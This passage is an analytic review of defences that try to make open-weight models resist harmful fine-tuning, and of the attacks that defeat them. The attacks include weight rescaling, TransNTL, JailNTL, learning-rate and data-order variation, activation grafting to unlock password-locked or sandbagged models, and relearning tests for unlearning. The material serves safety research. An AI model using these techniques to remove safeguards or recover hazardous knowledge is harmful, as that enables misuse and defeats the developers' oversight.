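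A more important limit is that the theorems concern only defences that work by raising the largest curvature. In the main text, Rosati and colleagues claim that their attack applies to any defence that makes harmful training take as long as possible, but they are more careful in an appendix. There they examined TAR, RepNoise and several unlearning methods, and found singular values much like those of the undefended model, with none above about 15. These methods don't raise curvature in the way the theorems describe, and Rosati and colleagues write that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class". The methods did fail under other attacks in the same paper, but that is an experimental finding that the theorems don't imply.

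Filtering the training data also falls outside the theorems, since it removes material and does not alter curvature. Curvature can't guarantee tamper resistance, and Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removal alone can't either. Their simplest example is a model that outputs a·x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is x. At a = 0 the output is always 0, so it carries no information about the answer. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, which makes the model always right.

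They also attacked the models from *Deep Ignorance* by rescaling some of their weights before training, which takes almost no computation. Language models compare words by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys (unrelated to access control). Multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 leaves every product the same but changes how the model responds to training. After 293 training steps on WMDP biology questions, the strongly filtered model answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly without this change and 69.3% with it. The unfiltered model scored 68.9%.

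They conclude that the filtered model's resistance was an artefact of how its weights were scaled, but the evidence doesn't go that far. On questions that were not in the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so some of the gap remained. The comparison was also uneven, because the attacker rescaled the filtered model to speed up its training but used the unfiltered model as released. O'Brien and colleagues' own test lasted about 10,000 steps. The experiment does show that measuring resistance on the released weights alone is not enough when an attacker can easily rewrite them. In another test, on a tiny language model that had unlearned a task, the same kind of rescaling cut the number of steps needed to recover the task from 280 to 25.

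A defender who wants to answer the sceptics therefore has to prove a minimum cost for the fastest attack, including attacks that begin by rewriting the model. If T is any rewriting that preserves the outputs and A is any training method within the attacker's budget, the guarantee must have the form

cost of A on T(θ) ≥ B, for every allowed A and T

B must also be large enough to matter, and honest users must still be able to use the model. No defence described so far has such a proof, and experiments can't provide one.

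A defence outside the class that the theorems cover may still be possible. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues transfer a model into a different architecture that makes retraining use more memory. Rosati and colleagues count training steps and extra parameters rather than memory, so this kind of defence needs its own analysis. They also suggest raising curvature only for harmful data, which would at least remove the objection that SpecDef stops all fine-tuning.

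### Withholding part of the model

Rosati and colleagues recommend traditional security methods instead, and name hardware attestation, functional encryption and model compilation. Most such proposals publish something less than a complete working model. Casper and colleagues note that when users can't run the full model independently, this isn't an open-weight release in the usual sense. The developer gets closer to the position of someone who publishes an encrypted file, but the release loses some of what made open weights useful.

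The simplest version withholds a few of the weights. AdaLoc, the method in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their weights and sets the top 5% to zero. The removed values are the key. Without them, an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 81.4% to 1.2%, about the level of guessing. Authorised users adapt the model by training only the key weights, so the rest of the published file never changes. This keeps the lock working after the owner updates the model, which earlier locks of this type failed to do. After such updates, people without the key could reach 76% to 87% on CIFAR-100 with three earlier methods, but only 1% with AdaLoc.

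AdaLoc's proven guarantee is weaker than these numbers suggest. Zeroing a fraction α of the weights in each of L layers multiplies an upper bound on the outputs' variation by at most (1 − α)^L. For 5% and 12 layers, that factor is 0.54, which is far from enough to make the model useless. The proof also assumes independent random weights, which trained networks don't have. It covers only the locked model as released, so it doesn't show that the missing weights are hard to retrain. The attacker also knows where the missing weights belong, because those positions contain zeros.

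The designers did test retraining by an attacker who had 20% of the original data. Accuracy recovered to at most 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with about 90% for authorised users. These figures are surprisingly low. A new network trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10's training set, or 10,000 labelled pictures, normally classifies well over half of the test pictures correctly. Either setting 5% of the weights to zero makes the other 95% a worse starting point for training than random numbers, or the attack was weak. The paper gives no result for a new network trained on the same data, and it leaves attacks that exploit the rule for choosing the key to later research. The designers also tested only classifiers, whereas the sceptics are mostly concerned with models that generate text.

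The key adds no computing once it is in place, but it has to be stored. At two bytes per weight, 5% of a seven-billion-weight model is 700 megabytes, and 5% of K3.1 Pro is 280 gigabytes. An application on a small device typically has around 10 megabytes of protected memory. A licensed user who holds the key in ordinary memory can write the values back and have a complete, unrestricted model to fine-tune, copy or publish. This also applies to the key that El Feghali and colleagues propose, which rearranges weights.

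*Gradient Immunity* (2026) reverses the arrangement. The provider leaves most of the weights open for anyone to train, and freezes or encrypts a small set that matters for safety. The attacker in its experiments has a small budget and changes only the open weights. But freezing doesn't protect weights in a downloaded file, since the file's owner can edit every number in it. Encryption could protect them if the user's computer could run the encrypted part without revealing it, which again requires special hardware or cryptography.

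Choi's *Secret Coordinates* tries to restrict editing while leaving use open to everyone. The developer uses a secret key to rewrite the weights so that the outputs stay the same but simple edits no longer have the intended effect. A key holder can translate the model back and edit it normally. Choi proves that editing is harder without the key than with it, but only for one kind of edit in a two-layer linear model. A key holder could also publish the translated weights, which would let anyone edit the model.

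Other locks are a kind of benign backdoor: the model works properly only when the input contains a secret signal. The locked image models in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) are unusable unless the picture contains a hidden trigger. *LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026) adds disruptive noise inside the model and cancels it only when the input carries a 32-bit credential, with negligible overhead. A random input has about a one in four billion chance of passing, but that figure covers only guessing, and Pei and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the weights or the computer's memory. Someone who holds the weights could delete the step that adds the noise. A licensed user has working credentials and can add them to any input they want the model to process.

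### Hardware and cryptography

Hardware can in principle restrict a licensed user too. With attestation, a chip signs a statement of what software it is running, and the provider sends the key that decrypts the model's weights only if that software is on an approved list. The weights are readable only inside a protected part of the chip, called an enclave. An approved program could answer questions, keep its filters on and block training, and the customer would never see the key.

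In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues study ways to tie a model to particular machines. Their "soft" locks make the model slower or less accurate when someone runs it with a different number format or with some weights removed. Their "hard" locks use cryptography to link the model to unique properties of the authorised device. They show that such locking is feasible against an attacker who has the weights and knows the architecture but has no authorised hardware. This includes someone who steals the weights, but not a dishonest customer who owns an authorised device.

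Against such a customer, the lock is only as secure as the enclave, and no theorem guarantees that a physical chip won't leak information. Attackers have extracted information from enclaves through side channels, such as timing or power use. If one person extracts the weights and publishes them, the lock no longer restricts anyone. Google already runs its Gemini models in enclaves on its own AI chips, so the technique is practical for large models, but those chips are in Google's data centres, where the customer can't touch them. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to be useful only in niche applications.

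Cryptography offers proofs of security that assume certain mathematical problems are hard. In functional encryption, a key reveals the result of one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. A provider could in theory encrypt a model and issue keys that reveal only its answers to permitted requests. A licensed user holding such a key would still be restricted, but could share the key. Homomorphic encryption, a related technique, lets a computer work on encrypted numbers, but the result is also encrypted. The user has to ask the holder of the secret key to decrypt each answer, so the model becomes a kind of service.

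The obstacle is computational overhead. Pei and colleagues describe the overhead of homomorphic encryption as prohibitive for small devices that must respond quickly, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether the method is practical for the largest models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise describes cryptographic methods as promising but not yet demonstrated at that scale. Functional encryption is even harder because it must reveal the final answer while hiding every intermediate step.

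Obfuscation would remove the need for a key. It compiles a program into a form that anyone can run but nobody can usefully take apart, so a developer could seal the model and its restriction together. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can do this perfectly for every program, where "perfectly" means revealing nothing beyond the program's inputs and outputs. Weaker forms exist in theory, but nobody has applied them to a large language model. Even if obfuscation were perfect, anyone who can run the model could distil it by training an unlocked copy on its outputs. The copy would learn only what those outputs reveal, so distillation is a much bigger problem for an owner protecting a product than for a developer hiding knowledge of weapons.

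Schemes that release runnable weights while hiding the originals require less computation but lack comparable guarantees. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) defines security for these schemes as a game in which the attacker receives the released weights and tries to recover the originals or to run the model as efficiently as its owner can. The definitions have so far been most useful for proving schemes insecure. A scheme that prevents recovery of the original weights may still be worthless, because an attacker doesn't need them if other weights work equally well.

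*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes short cryptographic proofs that show, without revealing a model's weights, that an update stayed within declared limits, such as a cap on how many weights it changed. For GPT-2, an old and small language model, producing the proof took about six minutes on one processor core and checking it took 10.5 milliseconds. The limits apply to the weights, not the model's behaviour, so a small permitted change might still remove a safeguard. A website that hosts modified models could require such a proof before accepting an upload, but someone who fine-tunes a model at home never has to produce one.

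## Whether a barrier removes an ability or hides it

How hard a barrier is to defeat depends partly on whether it removes an ability or hides it. An attacker may need only a short training run or an altered input to recover an ability that is still in the weights, but has to teach the model a missing one from scratch. The model's behavior can look the same in both cases, as with the bilingual model that Lee and colleagues trained to stop showing its knowledge of Korean.

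There is reason to expect barriers in image classifiers to hide an ability rather than remove it. A classifier authorised for CIFAR-10 and restricted on STL-10 must still recognise a cat in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and STL-10 shows much the same animals and vehicles at a higher resolution. The restricted ability is mostly the authorised ability applied to slightly different pictures, so the developer can't delete it without ruining the product. Knowledge of dangerous viruses is easier to separate from a language model's other knowledge, so removing it is at least possible.

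### Repairing a barrier with authorised pictures

Hong, Shen and Liu, in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, tested restricted models on slightly altered versions of authorised pictures. An ordinary network trained on MNIST still read 95.6% of the digits correctly after the researchers added moderate random noise. Two models trained not to read digits on coloured backgrounds did worse, even though the developer had never meant to block noisy digits. The one trained with the original non-transferable method read 66.1% of the noisy digits correctly, and the one trained with CUTI-domain read 9.1%.

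As noise in the pictures increases, an ordinary network becomes less confident and its wrong answers vary. The restricted models became more confident and tended to give noisy pictures the same single label they gave restricted pictures, which means the noise set off the barrier. Hong and colleagues also found that small changes to the weights quickly raised the loss on authorised pictures but had much less effect on restricted ones. They conclude that training had taught the models to succeed on only a narrow range of inputs and fail on a wide range.

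An attacker with some authorised pictures can therefore set off the barrier at will by adding noise or blur. The attacker also has a good guide to the correct answer, because the model still classifies the clean picture normally. TransNTL, the attack that Hong and colleagues built on this, trains the model to give both versions the same answer:

minimise L_auth(θ) + λ · max over p of KL(f(p(x)), f(x))

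Here x is an authorised picture, p(x) is an altered copy, f gives the model's predicted probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. The maximum selects the alteration that changes the prediction most. The attack also trains the model to keep working when its weights change slightly.

The attacker in their tests had 10% of the authorised training data and no restricted pictures. The table gives accuracy on the restricted domain before and after the attack. VisDA pairs computer renderings of objects with photographs.

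| Authorised and restricted domains | Ordinary network | Original method | CUTI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, other digits | 47.5% | 12.2% → 37.6% | 8.7% → 48.4% |
| House numbers, other digits | 54.7% | 10.6% → 48.2% | 10.9% → 55.3% |
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 68.5% | 10.1% → 49.7% | 9.9% → 62.3% |
| STL-10, CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 11.1% → 60.3% | 10.2% → 65.2% |
| VisDA renderings, photographs | 34.0% | 5.5% → 22.5% | 10.3% → 31.2% |

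On three of the five pairs, the attacked CUTI-domain model did slightly better than a network that never had a barrier. Accuracy on authorised pictures fell by at most 4.6 points. Most of the gain came from training the model to give matching answers on clean and altered pictures. With CIFAR-10 authorised, the CUTI-domain model scored 9.9% on STL-10 after plain fine-tuning. Training for matching answers raised this to 59.3%, and training the model to tolerate weight changes added another three points. Six general tools for removing backdoors and watermarks mostly failed, although one raised CUTI-domain from 10.2% to 50.4% on CIFAR-10.

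These results suggest that the ability was hidden, because the attacker never showed the model a restricted picture. The model could have learned to classify afresh from the authorised pictures and applied that skill to the restricted domain, but later tests by Xiang and colleagues make this unlikely. With only 0.5% of the authorised data, which for CIFAR-10 is at most 300 pictures, TransNTL still raised CUTI-domain's accuracy on STL-10 from 9.0% to 60.6%. A network starting from random weights would normally do far worse with so few examples. The original method resisted this attack better, with accuracy rising only from 9.8% to 22.5%.

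TransNTL also undermines proof of ownership, which relies on the protected model failing on secretly marked pictures. On VisDA, the attack raised CUTI-domain's accuracy on marked pictures from 17.6% to 89.3%, almost the same as its 90.3% on unmarked ones, so the marks no longer proved ownership. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after the attack was 54.0% on marked pictures and 82.6% on unmarked ones, a difference an owner could still notice.

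Hong and colleagues propose making the same repair before release. The developer trains the model to answer consistently on clean and altered authorised pictures while keeping the barrier against the restricted domain. They applied this to CUTI-domain and repeated the attack.

| Authorised and restricted domains | CUTI-domain after attack | With the defence, before attack | With the defence, after attack |
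|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 62.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| VisDA renderings, photographs | 31.2% | 7.0% | 23.6% |

The defence prevented all of the recovery on one pair and only a small part of it on the other. Even the complete success doesn't show that the ability was gone, because TransNTL works by correcting inconsistent answers and has little to correct in a model that already answers consistently. The test also favoured the defence, since the defence and the attack use the same kinds of alteration.

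### Disguising pictures from an unchanged model

JailNTL, the attack by Xiang and colleagues, disguises restricted pictures as authorised ones without changing the model's weights. It trains one network to alter the restricted pictures and another to distinguish the results from real authorised pictures, and each improves by competing with the other. This competition alone could produce convincing authorised-looking pictures of the wrong thing, such as a dog in place of a cat. The attack therefore trains a third network to reconstruct the original picture from the disguised one, which forces the disguise to preserve the content. The complete attack also trains disguises in the opposite direction, from authorised to restricted.

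Preserving the content was essential to the attack. Against CUTI-domain, with CIFAR-10 as the authorised dataset, the attack reached only 14.9% accuracy on STL-10 without the reconstruction. Adding the reconstruction raised accuracy to 49.2%, and training in both directions raised it further to 64.7%.

The attack also uses the pattern of overconfident, repetitive answers that Hong and colleagues found. It adjusts the disguise until the model's confidence and mix of labels resemble those on authorised pictures. Without the weights, the attacker can't calculate gradients through the model and instead estimates them from how small changes to the input affect the outputs. These adjustments contributed little in the CUTI-domain example, since disguises made without them already reached 64.0%.

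Using 1% of the authorised data, the attack raised accuracy by 55.7 points, from 9.0% to 64.7%. With half as much data, it reached 63.0%. Xiang and colleagues also tried the attack on three other types of network and again recovered much of the accuracy on STL-10.

It was weaker on VisDA, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 25.4% for CUTI-domain and from 6.7% to 21.7% for the original method. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the larger visual difference between renderings and photographs. There was also less accuracy to recover, since the ordinary network in the TransNTL tests classified only 34.0% of those photographs correctly.

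JailNTL is strong evidence that the barrier hid the ability rather than removing it. The attack never changed the protected model's weights, and the attacker had no labels for the restricted pictures, so the network that disguised them could hardly have learned the answers. The protected model could already classify the objects once the pictures stopped triggering the barrier.

### Five barriers under fifteen attacks

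Hong and colleagues attacked five methods on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 in NTLBench, the benchmark that accompanies their survey. They used VGG-13, an older type of image network, and gave the attacker 10% of the training set. Five attacks used authorised data, four used labelled restricted data, and six used unlabelled restricted data. The last six come from domain adaptation and mostly train the model on its own guesses about unlabelled pictures.

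An ordinary network scored 65.7% on the restricted domain, which allows us to calculate how much of the lost accuracy an attack recovered:

share recovered = (accuracy after attack − accuracy before) ÷ (65.7 − accuracy before)

TransNTL raised CUTI-domain's restricted accuracy from 10.6% to 61.0%, recovering 50.4 of the 55.1 points that the barrier removed, or about 91%. The table shows the highest restricted accuracy that any attack reached with each kind of data, followed by the share recovered.

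| Method | Before attack | Authorised data | Unlabelled restricted data | Labelled restricted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 9.9% | 44.3% (62%) | 52.8% (77%) | 37.8% (50%) |
| CUTI-domain | 10.6% | 61.0% (91%) | 63.8% (97%) | 15.9% (10%) |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% (96%) | 42.1% (58%) | 53.3% (78%) |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% (86%) | 56.7% (78%) | 72.9% (118%) |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% (91%) | 43.6% (59%) | 58.4% (87%) |

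Every method lost at least three-quarters of its protection to at least one attack. Before the attacks, H-NTL looked best, with low accuracy on restricted data and almost no loss on authorised data, but TransNTL recovered 96% of the accuracy H-NTL had blocked. Among attacks using authorised data, TransNTL was the most effective against all five methods. The four basic kinds of fine-tuning with authorised data raised restricted accuracy to at most 16.2% for H-NTL and 38.1% for SOPHON, and barely affected the other three methods.

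SOPHON is designed to resist training on labelled restricted data, yet that attack gave the highest figure in the table, 72.9%. The attacked model did better than an ordinary network that had never trained on the restricted domain. Hidden ability can't explain all of this, so the labels must have taught the model something new. Before any attack, SOPHON was only 69.5% accurate on authorised pictures in this benchmark, so the version tested may have been weaker than its designers' own.

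The other results with labelled data are ambiguous. CUPI-domain's 58.4% could come from uncovering an old ability, learning from the new labels, or both. The survey doesn't give the accuracy of a new network trained on the same labelled pictures, which would help distinguish these explanations. Attacks with unlabelled pictures are better evidence that a barrier hides an ability, because a model training on its own guesses must already have some ability for those guesses to be useful.

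Some attacks destroyed the model without recovering the ability. Two of the six attacks with unlabelled data, AdaContrast and DIFO, left both the original method and CUTI-domain with 9% to 10% accuracy in both domains, about the level of guessing. Retraining the whole CUTI-domain model on labelled restricted pictures had a similar result, with 10.1% accuracy on authorised data and 8.8% on restricted data.

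A collapse like this can look like successful resistance if the tester reports only restricted accuracy. But an attacker can discard the ruined copy and try a different attack or a lower learning rate. PLUE, another of the attacks with unlabelled data, raised the same CUTI-domain model to 63.8% on the restricted domain and left it with 76.1% on the authorised one. The 15.9% in the last column is weak evidence that CUTI-domain resists labelled data, because the training in that run nearly destroyed the model, reducing authorised accuracy from 85.1% to 13.3%.

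### Language models that hide an ability behind a password

Researchers can't usually be sure in advance which abilities a language model's weights contain. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities deliberately. In one case, they trained a seven-billion-weight model to write good code when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could use the password to confirm that the ability was there, and they then tried to bring it out without the password.

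Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Explaining errors in code was an exception, because fine-tuning on reference explanations never brought the models up to the performance they showed with the password.

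Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on either code or mathematics improved performance on both. This often worked even when each area had its own password. A few examples from one area are unlikely to have taught the model another, so the training must have weakened a general tendency to answer badly. However, training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

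Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers had no good examples and could only mark answers right or wrong. The locked model had to succeed occasionally so that there was something to reward. The method did worse in mathematics because the model that the locked model imitated was so bad at it.

Most of these locks were added by fine-tuning, which may make only shallow changes to a model. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained a tiny model, with 18 million weights, to be locked from the start. Unlocking it took two to four times as much data, but the total was still small. They note that they had trained their models specifically on the hidden skill, which may make it easier to bring out than abilities hidden in other ways. Their locks were not designed to resist fine-tuning, unlike those made with TAR and SEAM.

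In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) later recovered locked abilities without retraining, by altering a small part of the model's internal activations while it ran. On eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between locked and unlocked accuracy. As they increased the size of the change, accuracy stayed low up to a threshold and then jumped, which suggests that the lock works like a switch. Their method needs a few examples of the model's activations when it is unlocked, which an outsider without the password might not have.

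*Activation Flow* (2026) removes that requirement by using a small number of correct answers. Across six locked models, it raised average accuracy on four-choice science questions from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning and 92% for models answering normally. Random guessing would score 25%, so a model that scores 5% must usually be able to identify the right answer in order to avoid it.

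Le and colleagues' changes did not restore coherent answers in models protected by circuit breaking, apparently because later layers scrambled the activations again. The knowledge may still have been there, since O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking.

Attacks that don't retrain the model also got past SEAM and TAR in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026). Across three tests, they raised the success rate of harmful requests from at most 2% to 73–96% for SEAM, and from 4–29% to 26–62% for TAR. The paper's partial fix, which trains the model against one of these attacks, lowered success rates by 16 to 21 percentage points. The attacks supply no new knowledge, so the defended models must already have had the knowledge they used to answer. But Kuo and colleagues trained both defences to refuse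 harmful requests, so their result doesn't settle whether TAR's separate safeguards for biology and chemistry remove knowledge or hide it.

### Telling hidden knowledge from quick relearning

Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that nobody knows how quickly a model must relearn a subject to show that it still had the knowledge. A model that recovers a subject in 100 steps may have remembered it or simply learned it quickly. Defences that slow training, such as SpecDef, make relearning speed an even less reliable test, because a model that still knew everything would appear unable to relearn.

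"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" proposes training the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others. Suppose a developer has tried to remove the dates of many historical events. The tester randomly divides the events into two groups, T and V, then fine-tunes the model on the dates in T and asks it for those in V. Learning when one event happened shouldn't reveal the date of an unrelated one. If accuracy on V returns to its level before the removal, the model must have kept those dates, and training on T only got it to output them.

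Deeb and Roger define complete removal with mutual information:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer to a question, and U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, U(θ) would not differ in any predictable way for a model that had truly lost this fact. Nobody can measure this directly for a large model, so the test on V serves as an estimate.

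They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly to Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The facts came from historical dates, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. The attacker trained on 628 questions and answered another 157. To measure the result, they compared the unlearned model with the original after both had received the same training:

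recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V ÷ original model's accuracy on V

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged other knowledge. Most of the information was therefore still in the weights.

The same test gave a different result for invented people's birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again hid most of them, but the recovery rate was below 35% with the other two methods. That is close to no recovery, because guessing earns some points, and a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% on V after training on T. These two methods seem to have removed most of what the model had recently learned, so tests that use freshly taught facts can make unlearning look better than it is.

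Deeb and Roger also tested a RepNoise model supplied by its developers. After trying many settings, they reached an accuracy on V as high as when they fine-tuned the original model. This suggests that much of the harmful information stays in the weights.

Training on unrelated material provides a similar test. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that had been trained to forget certain content and recovered it after fine-tuning on harmless text that didn't contain it, so they can't have learned it from that text. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines why this happens, using small networks whose workings researchers can read directly. In these networks, fine-tuning on unrelated rules moved the weights almost exactly back along the path that the erasure had taken.

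The test with two groups of facts can miss knowledge if a model hides each fact in a different way. It also doesn't work for skills, because practising some programming problems makes a model better at others. An improvement on V therefore wouldn't show that the skill had been hidden rather than removed.

For skills, researchers need a matched model that never had the ability, as Lee and colleagues had for Korean. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) show why in *Source-Free Class Relearning*. They retrained only the final layer of image classifiers that had unlearned one class, using random feature values instead of real pictures. Models from several unlearning methods could then recognize the class again. But a network trained from the start without that class can also learn to recognize it to some extent this way, because features learned from other classes help to distinguish it. In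 their comparison, only some of the unlearning methods left a model that was easier to restore than the network that had never seen the class.

The same controls could settle the ambiguous NTLBench results. An attacker could train a restricted model on labelled STL-10 pictures of five classes, then test it on the other five. If the ability was merely hidden, the restricted model should be about as accurate as an ordinary network given the same training. A new network given that training would show how much accuracy comes from the labels alone. This takes little compute for small image classifiers. For a skill such as finding software flaws in a model like K3.1 Pro, the matched control would be a second model trained from scratch without that skill, which few developers could afford to build just for a test.

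## Whether defences hold when the attacker adapts

Developers often report that their language-model defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in the review by Casper and colleagues, the best result in tests run by other people was several hundred steps. Both sides can be reporting honestly, because developers can only report on the attacks they tried, and someone else may find a stronger one. The dispute is largely about how hard each side tried to break the defence, and re-tests can settle part of it.

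### Repeating the inventors' attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, and RepNoise, which turns a model's activations on harmful text into noise. They attacked the developers' released models using only fine-tuning, which both defences are meant to resist. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers had at first reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

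Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise using its inventors' code, data, settings and scoring, changing only the order of the attacker's training examples. The original code always presented them in the same order, so Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an ordinary Llama-2 model after the same attack. The inventors' published figures fell within the range of the five runs, so their result was real, but an attacker could do better by repeating the attack with the examples in a different order.

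TAR also held up less well when it was re-tested. In its developers' tests, two of three attacks left the model scoring at about chance level on hazardous biology questions, and the third raised its score to about 45%. In the re-test, each of the three attacks raised the score above 60% in the best of five runs. Without a defence, the same Llama model scores about 70%.

A defence that usually works is weak protection against someone who can repeat the attack. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

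1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run of an attack has an independent 20% chance of breaking a defence, an inventor who runs it once will probably find that the defence held. An attacker who runs it five times has a 67% chance of breaking the defence, and one who runs it ten times has an 89% chance.

The quality of the attack code also mattered. RepNoise's inventors wrote their own, which trained the model to predict the answers, the questions and the filler that pads short texts to a common length. Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training library and trained only on the answers. The protected model then became as harmful as the unprotected one, and did so more consistently. Qi and colleagues also found that 75% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data for training and attacking it. This overlap could have favoured either the defence or the attack, but it makes the published score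 a poor guide to how the model handles new questions.

Qi and colleagues got around an early version of TAR without training the model further. The model scored 25%, no better than guessing, on the standard test, which compares the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D. When they put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the answer from the full reply, it scored above 45%. A later version, which TAR's inventors trained on cleaner data, no longer had this weakness.

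### Instability mistaken for resistance

Qi and colleagues then looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs the attacker's loss rose sharply within the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that the resulting weight changes damaged the model so badly that it could no longer do well on the test. If so, an attacker could avoid this damage by training more carefully.

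A new attack on TAR used about as much computation as the attacks TAR had withstood, but made much smaller changes to the weights at the start. The loss then fell smoothly, and the model regained most of its hazardous knowledge in every run.

Researchers disagree about whether a defence has succeeded when an attack ruins the model. Rosati and colleagues, following Henderson and colleagues, count this as a success for the defender, and SEAM is designed to produce this outcome. But as with the image classifiers that collapsed under attack, the attacker can start again from the original download, so a ruined model is good evidence for the defence only if no gentler attack works.

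The re-tests also suggest that neither defence had removed the knowledge it was meant to remove. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text that Tamirisa and colleagues had wanted it to remember restored much of its hazardous biology score. The evidence is weaker for TAR, because that text came from a collection already filtered for relevance to biology and may have contained some of what the model relearned.

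### How the inventors replied

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the main finding about TAR. After fixing the software bug in their test attacks, they also found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depends on the order of the data. Their revised paper therefore claims resistance to about 500 steps instead of thousands. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, which is beyond the revised claim, so the two groups now mostly agree on the facts.

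Tamirisa and colleagues summarise the results as an average over all their attacks, but Qi and colleagues think a security test should report the worst case. In the original paper, 20 of the 28 biology attacks used the same training text with different settings. Only two attacks used lightweight fine-tuning, and those two were the ones that succeeded. In a hypothetical case where 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is 27.9%. That looks like a successful defence, but an attacker who knows about the two would get 65%.

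RepNoise's lead author, Domenic Rosati, also led the 2026 work on SpecDef, the defence that makes training diverge. In that work, Rosati and colleagues compare earlier methods, including RepNoise, and conclude that none of them withstands ordinary fine-tuning once the attacker varies the learning rate.

### Changing only the learning rate

Rosati and colleagues' comparison is useful because it changes little besides the model and the learning rate. They fine-tuned each model at five learning rates, with three runs at each, and counted the steps until it answered more than 60% of WMDP's hazardous biology questions correctly. The table gives the average number of steps at three of the rates, or the score after 510 steps if the model did not reach 60%. RMU is an ordinary unlearning method, and the filtered model is the strongly filtered one from *Deep Ignorance*.

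| Model | Score before attack | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no defence | 48.2% | 93 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% at end | 30 steps | 23 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% at end | 30 steps | 33 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% at end | 66 steps | 66 steps |
| Filtered training data | 40.8% | not given | 47.6% at end | 126 steps |

At the lowest rate, the undefended model passed 60% in 93 steps, while TAR had gained less than two points after 510. At ten times that rate, TAR failed after about 66 steps, which is very few, though three times as many as the undefended model needed at that rate. The attacker chooses the rate, so 66 steps is the better measure of TAR's strength.

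The result also conflicts with the revised claim that TAR holds for 500 steps. This may be partly because Tamirisa and colleagues tested one rate near the bottom of this range and two near the top, but none in between. However, the highest rate in the table lies between the two rates they had simulated during training, and TAR failed there too. Rosati and colleagues also attacked a slightly later version of Llama than the one Tamirisa and colleagues had tested. Nobody has yet run both groups' attacks on the same copy of the model.

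The models' starting scores differ for several reasons. Unlearning methods and TAR push a model's answers on hazardous subjects towards guessing, which scores 25%. Filtering only keeps specialist texts out of the training data, so the filtered model can still use general science and clues in the options to choose answers. O'Brien and colleagues also trained that model from scratch, on much less text than was used for Llama. The undefended Llama starts highest because nobody has tried to remove any of its knowledge.

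The step counts therefore measure gains of different sizes, since Llama has to gain 12 points to reach 60%, the filtered model 19 and TAR 31. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that this could distort the comparison, but point out that every earlier method eventually reached the target.

Llama probably gained 12 points in ten steps by learning to answer in the expected form. Ten steps are hardly enough to learn that much new biology, and Tamirisa and colleagues measured 70.5% for a near-identical model without any training. Some of the other models' gains probably have the same cause.

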